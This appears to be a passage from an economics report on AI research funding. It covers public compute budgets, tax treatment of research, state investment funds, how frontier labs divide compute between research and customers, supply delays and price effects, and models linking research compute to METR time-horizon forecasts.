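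The $46 billion in the Pentagon's request is mainly of this kind. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) describes government-owned computing centers in the United States and abroad, small containerized systems for the field, and some capacity that contractors would own and operate. (The Defense Department has used the name Department of War since 2025.) The money would pay for about five and a half campuses like the 200-megawatt one that Van Nieuwerburgh priced at $8.2 billion.

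That would be by far the largest public outlay on AI computing, but only about 6% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend on capital expenditure in 2026. The centers would also support military operations, so only part of the cost would be research. If chip supply were tight, the purchase could slow research at private labs by raising the price they pay for chips.

### Public computing

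Publicly owned computers help scientists who can't afford to rent enough chips. The Department of Energy asked for $1.2 billion for 2027 to set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would run the Genesis Mission and support AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories. The president's budget mentions seven machines, while the American Institute of Physics names three new ones: Lux, Equinox and Solstice.

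The administration planned to pay for the office with money Congress had set aside for hydrogen projects. The House energy bill gave the office no money but raised the budget of the department's Office of Science by $275 million, although the president had asked for a $1.11 billion cut, according to Hill Heat's *Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Under this bill, scientists could get more money overall but fewer AI machines.

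The full $1.2 billion would cover only about a seventh of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's campus. Such machines would greatly help a university group that needs a few hundred chips for a month, but they would not let the government train a model to compete with those of the frontier labs.

The European Union's InvestAI initiative includes a €20 billion fund for planned "AI gigafactories," public-private computing centers for training large models. China's government helps pay for computing and gives companies data for training models, according to SCSP (2024), an American think tank that wants more public research funding.

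### How the United States taxes research

Tax rules reach far more AI research than grants do, because companies get the benefit without applying for it and choose the projects themselves. For decades, American companies could deduct research costs from taxable income in the year they paid them. A 2017 law ended this starting in 2022, to offset part of the cost of other tax cuts. Companies then had to spread deductions over five years for research in the United States and 15 years for research abroad. The rule also covered software development, so it applied to most of AI labs' work.

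The five-year period began in the middle of the first year, so companies could deduct only 10% of the cost that year. They deducted 20% in each of the next four years and the last 10% in the sixth. The table shows how much tax a company saves by deducting $1 billion of research spending at the federal rate of 21%.

| Year | Deduction spread over time | Immediate deduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $21 million | $210 million |
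| 2 to 5 | $42 million a year | $0 |
| 6 | $21 million | $0 |
| Total | $210 million | $210 million |

Say a company earned $1 billion in revenue and spent all of it on research. For tax purposes, it still had a profit of $900 million and owed $189 million. It would have had to borrow, sell shares or cut research to pay.

The company got the $189 million back over the next five years. If its investors required a 10% annual return, the delay cost it about $43 million, or 4.3% of what it had spent on research.

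The rule hurt growing companies the most. Once a company had spent the same amount each year for six years, its deductions from earlier years made up for the ones it had to postpone. But a company that doubled its research spending every year could never deduct more than 29% of what it spent that year.

In July 2025, Congress restored immediate tax deductions for research done in the United States, retroactive to the start of the year. Companies could also deduct research costs from 2022 to 2024 that they had not yet deducted, over one or two years, which gave many of them a one-time cash gain. They must still spread deductions for research abroad over 15 years, which gives American companies a reason to hire at home.

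Immediate deductions for research costs help profitable companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft pay for research today by lowering their current taxes. A lab with no taxable profit gains nothing right away, but it can carry its losses forward to offset up to 80% of its taxable income if it later becomes profitable.

### Tax credits and deductions for equipment

The United States also has a research tax credit, which reduces the tax a company owes rather than its taxable income, as a deduction would. Under the simpler of two methods, the credit is 14% of a company's research costs above half of its average annual research spending over the previous three years. A company that averaged $2 billion and now spends $6 billion would get 14% of $5 billion, or $700 million, before an adjustment that takes away about a fifth. Eligible costs include researchers' wages and computers rented for research.

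The research tax credit rewards growth in research spending, but a company that owes no tax has to save the credit for later. The credit also covers research that a company would have done anyway, so the cost to the government per extra experiment can be high.

The 2025 law lets companies deduct the full price of equipment in the first year. This applies to chips but not to most data center buildings, whose owners deduct the cost over 39 years. Under the ordinary schedule for computers, a company deducts 20% of the price in the first year and the rest over the next five. A company that buys $1 billion of chips and has enough profit to use the full deduction saves $210 million of tax in the first year instead of $42 million. That leaves it with $168 million more in cash that year, but it pays that much more tax in later years.

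Taxes can be added to the formula for desired capital that Wachter and Wachter used. The required return plus depreciation, *r + δ*, is multiplied by

*(1 − τ × Z) ÷ (1 − τ)*

where *τ* is the tax rate and *Z* is the present value of the deductions for each dollar of equipment. With immediate deductions, *Z* is 1 and the factor is 1. With ordinary deductions and a required return of 10%, *Z* is about 0.85 and the factor about 1.04. If *α* is 1/3, removing that extra 4% raises the amount of chips a company wants by about 6%. By comparison, the capex of the four largest hyperscalers rose by 84% in a year, so tax rules can account for only a small part of the boom.

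The effect on cash may matter more than the formula implies. Zwick and Mahon (2017), in *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior*, studied earlier deductions of this kind at more than 120,000 American companies. Firms responded strongly when the deduction brought them cash immediately, but not when the cash came later. Small firms responded about twice as much as large ones. The timing hardly mattered to hyperscalers when they had so much cash, but it matters more now that free cash flow has turned negative at three of them.

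### State equity funds

When a government buys shares, it gets a stake in any profits and some influence over the company. The Pentagon's 2027 request includes $1 billion for a National Security Investment Fund, which would buy stakes in areas such as AI hardware and critical minerals and then fund itself from the returns. Another $20 billion would cover expected losses on loans by the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, which has authority to lend up to $200 billion. Both sums depend on the reconciliation bill that Rogers expects to fail.

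China has used state funds on a much larger scale, through what are called guidance funds. A government puts in some of the money and seeks the rest from companies, banks and other investors. The fund buys shares in companies in industries the government wants to develop. By 2022 officials had set up 2,107 guidance funds with a combined target of 12.84 trillion yuan ($1.86 trillion), according to CSET, the Georgetown University center. The funds had raised 6.51 trillion yuan ($940 billion), about half the target.

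The gap between a fund's target and the amount it raises exists because the target includes money that officials only hope others will invest. If a city announces a fund of 10 billion yuan, puts in 2 billion and raises only 3 billion from others, the fund is half its announced size. The money raised is not all public, and most of it goes to industries other than AI, so neither the targets nor the amounts raised measure Chinese spending on AI.

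Chinese officials also give smaller subsidies directly. In 2018 the company iDeepWise won a government-backed competition and received $75,400 in cash and $3 million in research subsidies over three years. The next year, Huawei's venture arm invested in it. CSET suggests awards like this can help a young company attract other money, though a company good enough to win might have attracted it anyway.

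The Persian Gulf states' funds invest oil and gas income, much of it abroad. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor, joined OpenAI's latest funding round and was an early investor in Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture. Qatar's sovereign fund bought shares in Anthropic in 2025. Saudi Arabia's fund owns Humain, which builds data centers in the country.

Sovereign funds bring foreign savings to American labs as ordinary equity, which can pay for researchers as well as computing. The funds can wait many years for a return, but their governments may also want data centers at home or access to advanced chips. Those governments' budgets depend on energy prices. A country that exports three million barrels of oil a day loses about $11 billion a year when the price falls by $10 a barrel, and may have less to invest.

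### Whether public money adds to private research

Public funding could replace private research spending if companies use it for projects they would have paid for themselves. It could increase private spending if it produces discoveries companies want to develop, or pays for laboratories and skills they can reuse.

Comparing industries that receive more and less public research money doesn't show whether the money raises private spending, because governments often fund industries with good prospects, where companies would have spent more anyway. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, avoided this problem by using military research budgets, which often change because of wars and politics. They predicted each industry's defense research money from the country's total and the industry's usual share of it. Then they checked whether companies' own research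 spending rose afterward, using data on industries in rich countries and on individual French firms.

In the 2019 version of one study, 10% more government-funded research in an industry led to 5% to 6% more privately funded research there. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries, and the additional research raised productivity. ITIF (2019), a think tank in Washington, used a figure of 4.3% from the study to calculate that each dollar of government defense research in the United States brought roughly another dollar of private research.

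The elasticity cannot be applied directly to AI. A 10% increase in federal AI research would cost about $420 million. If that raised the $37.0 billion of business AI research by 5% to 6%, each public dollar would bring in about $5 of private money, and even more at today's level of private spending. An effect that large is hard to believe, because the frontier labs base their budgets on expected sales and the supply of chips. The ratio of one private dollar to each public dollar is a more cautious guide, although it too comes from industries where the government paid for a much larger share of research than it does in AI.

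Companies may also have spent more because defense research had a likely buyer and they expected weapons orders. A grant for AI theory doesn't give companies a reason to expect similar orders.

Some of the best evidence on tax relief comes from Britain. In *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?*, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) studied a 2008 change that gave more companies access to a generous scheme for small and medium-sized firms. The scheme's conditions included a limit of €86 million in assets. Companies just below that limit should otherwise resemble those just above it, so a difference in their later research is probably due to the tax relief. The economists sorted companies by their assets from before the change, so that companies could not affect the result by adjusting their size.

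Companies below the limit did considerably more research. The elasticity was about 2.6, so a 10% fall in the after-tax cost of research raised the amount by about 26%. These firms also filed more patents, so they had not merely relabeled other expenses as research. The economists think the response was so large because smaller firms often have trouble raising money.

Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen (2002), in *Do R&D Tax Credits Work?*, studied nine countries from 1979 to 1997 and found a smaller effect, with an elasticity of about 0.1 in the first year and close to 1 in the long run. The companies in their data were more typical in size, but the design is weaker because countries may change their tax rules for reasons that also affect research.

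The return to immediate deductions in 2025 lowered the after-tax cost of research by about 5% for a profitable company that required a return of 10%. With an elasticity of 1, research would eventually rise by 5%, and with an elasticity of 2.6, by 13%. The lower figure is the better guess for hyperscalers, which are very different from the small British firms behind the higher one, though an AI start-up with taxable income might respond more. Both estimates assume that companies can find more researchers and chips. If they can't, part of the tax relief would go to higher prices and pay, as the economist Austan Goolsbee found for federal research funding.

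### What public money still decides

Public budgets are now too small to have much direct effect on how fast the frontier labs train models. They still matter for research that no company expects to profit from soon. CIFAR, a Canadian institute that relies heavily on government money, started a research program on neural networks in 2004, when few companies were interested in them. Geoffrey Hinton led the program, and neural networks became the basis of modern AI.

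Grants also pay to train scientists. NSF expects that under the president's 2027 budget it could fund only 7% of the proposals it receives, down from 18%. Many of those grants support doctoral students, who need five years or more to finish, so the labs would not notice a shortage until around 2030. By then they might need fewer people if AI did more of the research. But if they still needed as many, a government that had cut training could not quickly make up the shortage.

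Some topics, such as independent tests of AI models, have little commercial value. A company has some reason to check its own model for dangerous abilities, but less reason to publish bad results or to develop tests for its competitors. In the United States, much of this work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The president asked to raise its budget from about $11 million to $27 million in 2027, which is about what Anthropic spent on research and development every 12 hours in the first half of 2026.

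## What the money buys: computing, researchers and delays

How much research a lab gets for its money depends on the share of its computing it uses for research rather than for customers, what chips and researchers cost, and how long it takes to get them.

### How labs divide their computing

Research compute is the computing that a lab does not use to serve customers. It consists of training compute, used to produce released models, and experimental compute, used to test ideas.

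Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its computing spending in 2024, using press reports about documents the company had shown investors. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference. It also reported $1 billion for research computing, but was spreading that cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full cost $2 billion and total research compute, including training, about $5 billion. The documents date from September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. They probably leave out the computing Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

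Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2025, out of a total computing bill of $16.3 billion. Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. The table adds MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026.

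| Company and period | Research compute | Inference | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $9 billion | $7 billion | 55% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Less than a third | Over 50% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
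| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

OpenAI's computing bill grew by $9.5 billion in 2025, and only about $4 billion (42%) of the increase went to research. Growth in customers does not always limit research this way. Anthropic's revenue rose much faster than its cost of serving customers in early 2026, so it could serve far more customers and still use most of its computing for research.

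Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's final training runs, meaning the runs that produced its released models, cost roughly $500 million in total, a tenth of its spending on research compute. For GPT-4.5, it used a range of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. With 60,000 chips, 120 days and $2 an hour, the run would cost about $346 million.

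Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs took similar shares of this spending at much smaller companies, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and falls to about 12% without that family of models. They had expected companies behind the frontier to spend less on experiments, because such companies can copy what works elsewhere. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it. Final runs account for a larger share of the actual computation than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while engineers fix bugs or wait for the next job.

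Labs also run models for their own staff, who use them to write code and analyze results. In accounts that separate only training from inference, this research expense could be mistaken for a cost of serving users. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that labs report internal use, training, experiments and service to customers as separate categories.

### Machines and pay

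Chan and colleagues also propose a measure they call the capital share of AI R&D spending:

*capital share = computing costs for research ÷ all research spending*

The figures below are rough calculations from Epoch AI's breakdown of three companies' expenses. The lower figures come from counting every cost except inference as research, and the higher ones from counting only research compute and staff.

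| Company | Research compute | Staff | Other costs | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.9 billion, including other costs | | At least 59% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | $86 million | 51–75% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | $48 million | 60–72% |

Computing probably made up a similar share of Anthropic's R&D spending in 2026. If two-thirds of its computing bill for the first half of the year was for research, it spent about $6.0 billion on research computing, or 61% of its $9.74 billion of R&D. In most industries, wages make up half or more of research spending, so AI labs are unusually exposed to equipment prices.

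A rising capital share could mean that AI is taking over researchers' work, but Chan and colleagues warn that it could also reflect larger training runs, waste or more expensive chips. For example, a lab that spends $600 million on computing and $400 million on pay has a capital share of 60%. If computing becomes 30% more expensive and the lab changes nothing else, that share rises to 66% and total costs rise by 18%, but the lab does no more research than before.

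### How much of the world's computing the labs use

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that five leading developers used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. It converted different chips to H100 equivalents based on each chip's theoretical maximum number of operations per second.

The best evidence is for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the supporting equipment, so 1.9 gigawatts could run about 1.3 million of them. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips each need about 2,090 watts but do 2.5 times as much work as an H100. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's chips matched the mix Nvidia was selling, which gives 1.74 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also describes a check based on OpenAI's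 computing spending and the going rental price, which gave 1.64 million.

The other estimates are weaker. The figure for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo that its rival OpenAI sent to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on computing. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for chips designed by Amazon and Google. Google and Meta own far more computing than their labs use, and neither discloses the labs' share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave updated estimates in September.

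| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. The world total is also uncertain, because manufacturers had sold about 20 million but some were not yet running. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were in use and the five developers had 38% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were in use and their share was 51%. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took only weeks, which favors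 the lower share. But chip makers sometimes record a sale before a cloud company receives the chips, which lengthens the gap between sale and use.

These totals include inference. If all five developers split their computing about evenly between research and users, as OpenAI did in 2025, their research took up roughly a fifth of the world's AI computing, and final training runs took up about 2%. The rest of the world's chips are used to serve customers of these and other developers, run freely downloadable models, and select posts and ads on social media, among other uses. A large rise in spending on AI chips can therefore add little to frontier research if most of the chips are used for other things.

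### When extra money raises prices

Suppose spending on AI research rises by 20% and prices rise by 8%. Labs can then buy only about 11% more chips and researchers' time, because 1.20 ÷ 1.08 is about 1.11. If labs used to buy 100 units at $1 each, they now spend $120. The same 100 units cost $108, and the remaining $12 buys about 11 more. The other $8 of new spending goes to suppliers for units they would have sold anyway.

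How far prices rise depends on how easily suppliers can expand. If supply grows by *η*% when the price rises by 1%, then growth in total spending by a factor of *G* raises the price by a factor of *G^(1/(1+η))*. The table shows the effect of a 20% rise in spending.

| Supply response, η | Rise in price | Rise in quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 3% |
| 1.4 | 8% | 11% |
| 5 | 3% | 16% |

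The formula applies to the whole market. A small lab that raises its budget by 20% hardly affects prices and gets almost 20% more, partly by outbidding others.

The supply of experienced researchers grows slowly because training one takes years. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Goolsbee compared US government research spending with scientists' pay in a large household survey. More government spending raised pay significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was closely tied to defense. He concluded that studies ignoring this effect could overstate the benefits of research funding by 30% to 50%. Companies without government money also had to pay more for scientists, so government spending could displace some of their research.

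Goolsbee's percentages may not carry over to AI labs, which spend more on computing than on people. But competition for a small group of researchers can still raise pay without adding researchers. In 2025, Meta offered top AI researchers very large pay packages. When one left another lab to join Meta, the field spent more on wages for the same number of researchers. Higher pay can attract more people to the field, but most will need years of experience before they can do the same work.

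Computing also became scarcer in 2026. By May, the price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, and Epoch AI considered demand from OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Prices had long been falling before that, with a one-year rental of an H100 dropping from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024. AI chips have typically delivered about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so the 2026 increase canceled roughly a year of improvement for anyone paying the new price.

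Labs with long contracts at fixed prices avoided much of the increase, but Anthropic did not, because it needed more computing than it had reserved. If it paid a premium of 30% on the $5.0 billion of short-term computing that Rijo reported for the third quarter, the same computing would have cost about $3.8 billion under a long contract. According to Nolan, Anthropic's operating margin, excluding stock-based pay and the charge for matching employees' donations, fell from 19% to 15% in one quarter, largely because of this cost.

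Anthropic intends to replace short-term computing with cheaper capacity of its own. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes its plan to set up data centers. Until those open, it depends on data centers that other companies have already built. It agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2, more than twice its computing bill for 2025. The deal gave Anthropic more computing for research, but the chips came from another frontier lab, so the world's supply did not grow.

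### Waiting for buildings, chips and power

High prices encourage suppliers to expand, but expansion takes time. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how long a lab waits between planning to invest in computing and using it.

| Value of the lab's computing | What it has to wait for | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of purchased chips | 6 months |
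| $3 billion | A data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data center and its power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Individual projects differ widely from these figures. SpaceXAI built the first part of Colossus in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion will take four to five years. The owner of a very large site can also open one building at a time and start using some chips long before construction ends.

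A lack of electricity can delay the opening of a finished building. The developer may have to wait for a utility to connect the site to the grid or build its own power plant, and large American plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Waiting is expensive if the chips have already arrived. Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus contains $5.6 billion of chips and other equipment. If this equipment loses 25% of its value a year, six months without power costs the owner about $750 million.

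A chip manufacturer that wants to expand an existing factory waits 12 to 18 months for the most advanced machines, most of which come from the Dutch company ASML. It then needs several months to install them and reduce defects. A new factory takes about three years to build, and permits can add more time.

Epoch AI argued that these waits would slow the growth of AI. Because nobody knows what a much larger investment will earn, investors prefer to expand in steps and see the results of each step before paying for the next. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait for results.

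OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing when Epoch AI made the forecast, and the amount was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion in about 2030, but modest delays would add up. Suppose the first 2.2-fold increase takes a year and each later one takes about four months longer than the one before, so that the steps lengthen by about a year for every tenfold increase in computing. OpenAI would then need a little over nine years instead of a little over five, which is close to Epoch AI's own estimate of 2035.

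Contrary to this argument, spending did not slow in 2026. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing for the year, three times what it spent in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $6.8 billion in all of 2025. Investors and suppliers also agreed to later steps before earlier ones had paid off, since Anthropic signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing to be delivered over many years.

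Late deliveries held down Microsoft's spending, and Anthropic paid extra for computing it could use immediately. A lab can avoid the wait by renting a finished data center, but the industry as a whole has to wait for new ones to be built. Some of the growth in spending came from higher prices, so the amount of computing grew less than spending did.

Epoch AI's forecast was therefore too pessimistic about its first year, but the largest delays it predicted come later, when labs need new chip factories. Epoch AI said the delays might be half as long as it assumed, and that governments or AI-assisted construction might shorten them further. Even a lab whose total computing stopped growing could train larger models for a while. If final training runs use 10% of its research compute, it could triple that share by cutting everything else by 22%, though it would then run fewer experiments.

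### How long labs can outgrow the industry

OpenAI's computing grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI could grow faster because it started with a small share of the total. After *t* years, a lab's share is

*share = starting share × (lab's yearly growth factor ÷ world's yearly growth factor)^t*

Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI and Anthropic, which together had perhaps 20% of the world's AI computing. If their computing quadruples every year and the world's triples, their share grows by a third each year. It reaches 36% after two years, 63% after four and 84% after five. Soon after that, their computing could grow no faster than the world's.

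If other labs grew too, the room for growth would run out sooner. If all five leading developers started with 38% and grew fourfold a year, they would have 80% by the middle of 2028. Some of that growth would come from within their own companies. Google and Meta could give their labs chips that now select ads, which requires no construction but could reduce the revenue that pays for the labs. Google would also have to choose between giving chips to Google DeepMind and renting them to cloud customers such as Anthropic.

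The dates depend on two growth rates, and Epoch AI warned that the record was too short to establish a trend. It assumed that the largest cloud companies' capital spending would keep growing by about 70% a year, but four of them spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If the faster growth in spending produces more chips and not just higher prices, the labs can keep growing quickly for longer without taking as much from others.

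Once the labs use most of the world's computing, their computing can keep growing fourfold only if the whole industry's does. Epoch AI estimates that AI capital spending would then have to more than double every year, even with better chips. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to rise to more than $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of the world's current output. Epoch AI considers this possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

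Computing would keep growing even if spending stopped rising. Suppose the world's stock has just tripled to 100 units, so that the last year's spending bought 67. If companies spend the same amount each year, chips improve by 30% a year and no old chips retire, the stock reaches 187 after one year, 299 after two and 446 after three. Yearly growth falls from 200% to 87%, then 60%, then 49%. A lab could soften the slowdown by moving computing from customers to research. Raising research's share from half to three-quarters would give it a one-time increase of 50% in research computing. It would also halve the computing left to serve customers, who help pay for the research.

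## How changes in funding change the timing of AI progress

A lab whose research computing grows more slowly reaches each level of capability later. To estimate how much later, forecasters need a way to measure capability and a theory of how computing raises it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve of how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon is the time a person would need, but models usually finish several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that most paid work is messier than these tasks, because METR chose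 tasks that a computer can score.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the 50% horizon of an early version of GPT-4 at about 4 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, at 5 hours 20 minutes. From 2019 to 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year.

### How experiments improve algorithms

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived a link between computing and the time horizon. They begin with effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms *A*. The time horizon *Y* depends on the product:

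*Y = F(A × C)*

If researchers find a training method that gets the same result with half the computing, *A* doubles, and the next model is as good as one trained with the old method on twice as many chips.

Researchers find better algorithms by testing ideas, which takes experimental compute *E*. Whitfill and colleagues use an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of ideas in general:

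*growth rate of A = k × E^λ ÷ A^β*

This equation describes how algorithms change over time. The constant *k* only sets the units, and the two exponents determine how research responds to funding.

The exponent *λ* measures how much research speeds up with more experimental compute. If *λ* is 1, twice the compute makes research twice as fast. If *λ* is 0.5, a lab needs four times the compute to go twice as fast, partly because teams working in parallel try the same things. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls *λ* the "stepping-on-toes parameter." Nobody has measured it well. Two recent models of AI development, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), assume 0.5 for a similar exponent.

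The exponent *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 1, algorithms that are twice as good improve half as fast, in percentage terms, for the same amount of experimentation. If *β* were 0, a lab could improve its algorithms at a steady percentage rate forever without adding chips.

Suppose *λ* is 0.5, *β* is 1 and a lab doubles *A* every year. After one year, *A* is twice as large, so the same experiments would improve it only half as fast. To keep its algorithms improving twofold a year, the lab has to double *E^0.5* each year, which means quadrupling its experimental compute each year.

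In general, algorithms improve at a constant rate only if *E^λ* grows as fast as *A^β*. This gives

*growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E*

These are continuous growth rates, so growing fourfold a year is twice as fast as growing twofold, because it takes two doublings instead of one. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for *λ ÷ β* at OpenAI. At that ratio, if experiments grew fourfold a year, algorithms would improve about 3.7-fold a year.

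The law of motion leaves out researchers, human or AI, so it rules out software-only acceleration, in which AI speeds up its own progress through better algorithms without more hardware.

### From research computing to time horizons

Between 2018 and 2025, OpenAI's research compute grew at a roughly constant rate, and so did the time horizon of its models. Whitfill and colleagues show that, given the law of motion, both can be true only if a 1% increase in effective compute always raises the time horizon by the same percentage, *γ*. The function *F* is then a power law:

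*Y = constant × (A × C)^γ*

The growth rate of the time horizon is *γ* times the combined growth rates of *C* and *A*. If a lab always divides its research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both parts grow at the same rate as the total, so

*growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of research compute*

Everything before the last term is constant, so halving the growth rate of research compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

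Whitfill and colleagues estimated *γ* at 0.454, which makes the constant about 0.89. If research compute grew fourfold a year, the time horizon would double every 6.8 months, close to the seven months METR measured. For their forecasts, they instead used the ratio of the two past growth rates, which was near 1.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies may sharply reduce their investment if it fails to bring in revenue. Training compute would then grow much more slowly than its recent fivefold a year, and capability would depend more on algorithmic progress. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, better algorithms make up for little of this slowdown, because a lab that can't afford more training usually can't afford more of the experiments that improve algorithms either.

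### The test on Llama and Qwen

The power law predicts that if several models share the same algorithms and differ only in training compute, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line. The slope is *γ*, and it should be the same for every family of models, even if one family has better algorithms than another. Whitfill and colleagues could test this prediction.

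They used two families of freely downloadable models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. METR's tasks had been run directly only on the Llama models, and less carefully than usual, so most of the horizons were inferred from scores on other benchmarks. The line fitted to the chart's 30 points had a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark, but the same slope for all of them. That slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

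The line flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so the ratio of training data to model size differed between models. Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same training loss, a measure of prediction error. This raised the R² to 0.949. On the adjusted line, ten times as much training compute with the same algorithms makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

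A high R² is weaker evidence here than it seems, because larger models in a family nearly always do better and many rising curves would fit well. A curve that flattens slightly fits even better, with an R² of 0.972. The test also covers only training compute. It compares models that share the same algorithms, so it provides no support for the claim that experiments drive algorithmic progress, which accounts for about half of the growth in the formula.

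Whitfill and colleagues checked that half indirectly. They subtracted the effect of training compute from the growth of METR's time horizons and attributed the rest to better algorithms. They estimated that algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year, in line with an earlier estimate from other data, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

### The 2025 forecast, one year later

Whitfill and colleagues used their model to ask what would happen if OpenAI's computing followed the company's spending projections, which the news site The Information published in September 2025. In those projections, computing keeps growing at about its past rate until 2028 and then grows more slowly. They assumed that growth would stay at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030 and that chips would keep getting cheaper as quickly as before.

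If computing had kept to its old trend, AI would have reached 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2029. With the slowdown, it would do so in 2033. The slowdown would delay 80% reliability on month-long tasks by seven years, but 50% reliability on week-long tasks by only about two. Harder milestones are delayed more because AI reaches them later, so more of the wait falls in the years of slow growth. With the flattening curve, even the week-long milestone would be delayed by seven years.

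Progress in 2026 was much faster than either version of the forecast. Ajeya Cotra of METR recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the old trend pointed to a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Her median guess in January was 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, although the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long.

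In November, METR published estimates based on longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. If the 50% horizon was 40 hours in November and a month of work is 167 hours, AI would reach month-long tasks in mid-2027 at that pace, or in early 2028 if horizons went back to doubling every seven months. Either way, AI would reach them by about the time the projected slowdown in computing begins, so the slowdown could hardly delay them.

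The faster progress also conflicts with strict proportionality. Horizons that double every 3.6 months instead of every seven are growing almost twice as fast, so if research compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would have had to grow about 15-fold a year to explain the change, and nothing suggests that it did. OpenAI committed about three times as much money to computing in 2026 as it spent in 2025, and higher rental prices probably canceled much of the gain from better chips. Something other than the amount of computing must have sped up progress, unless the new tasks make recent models look better than they are.

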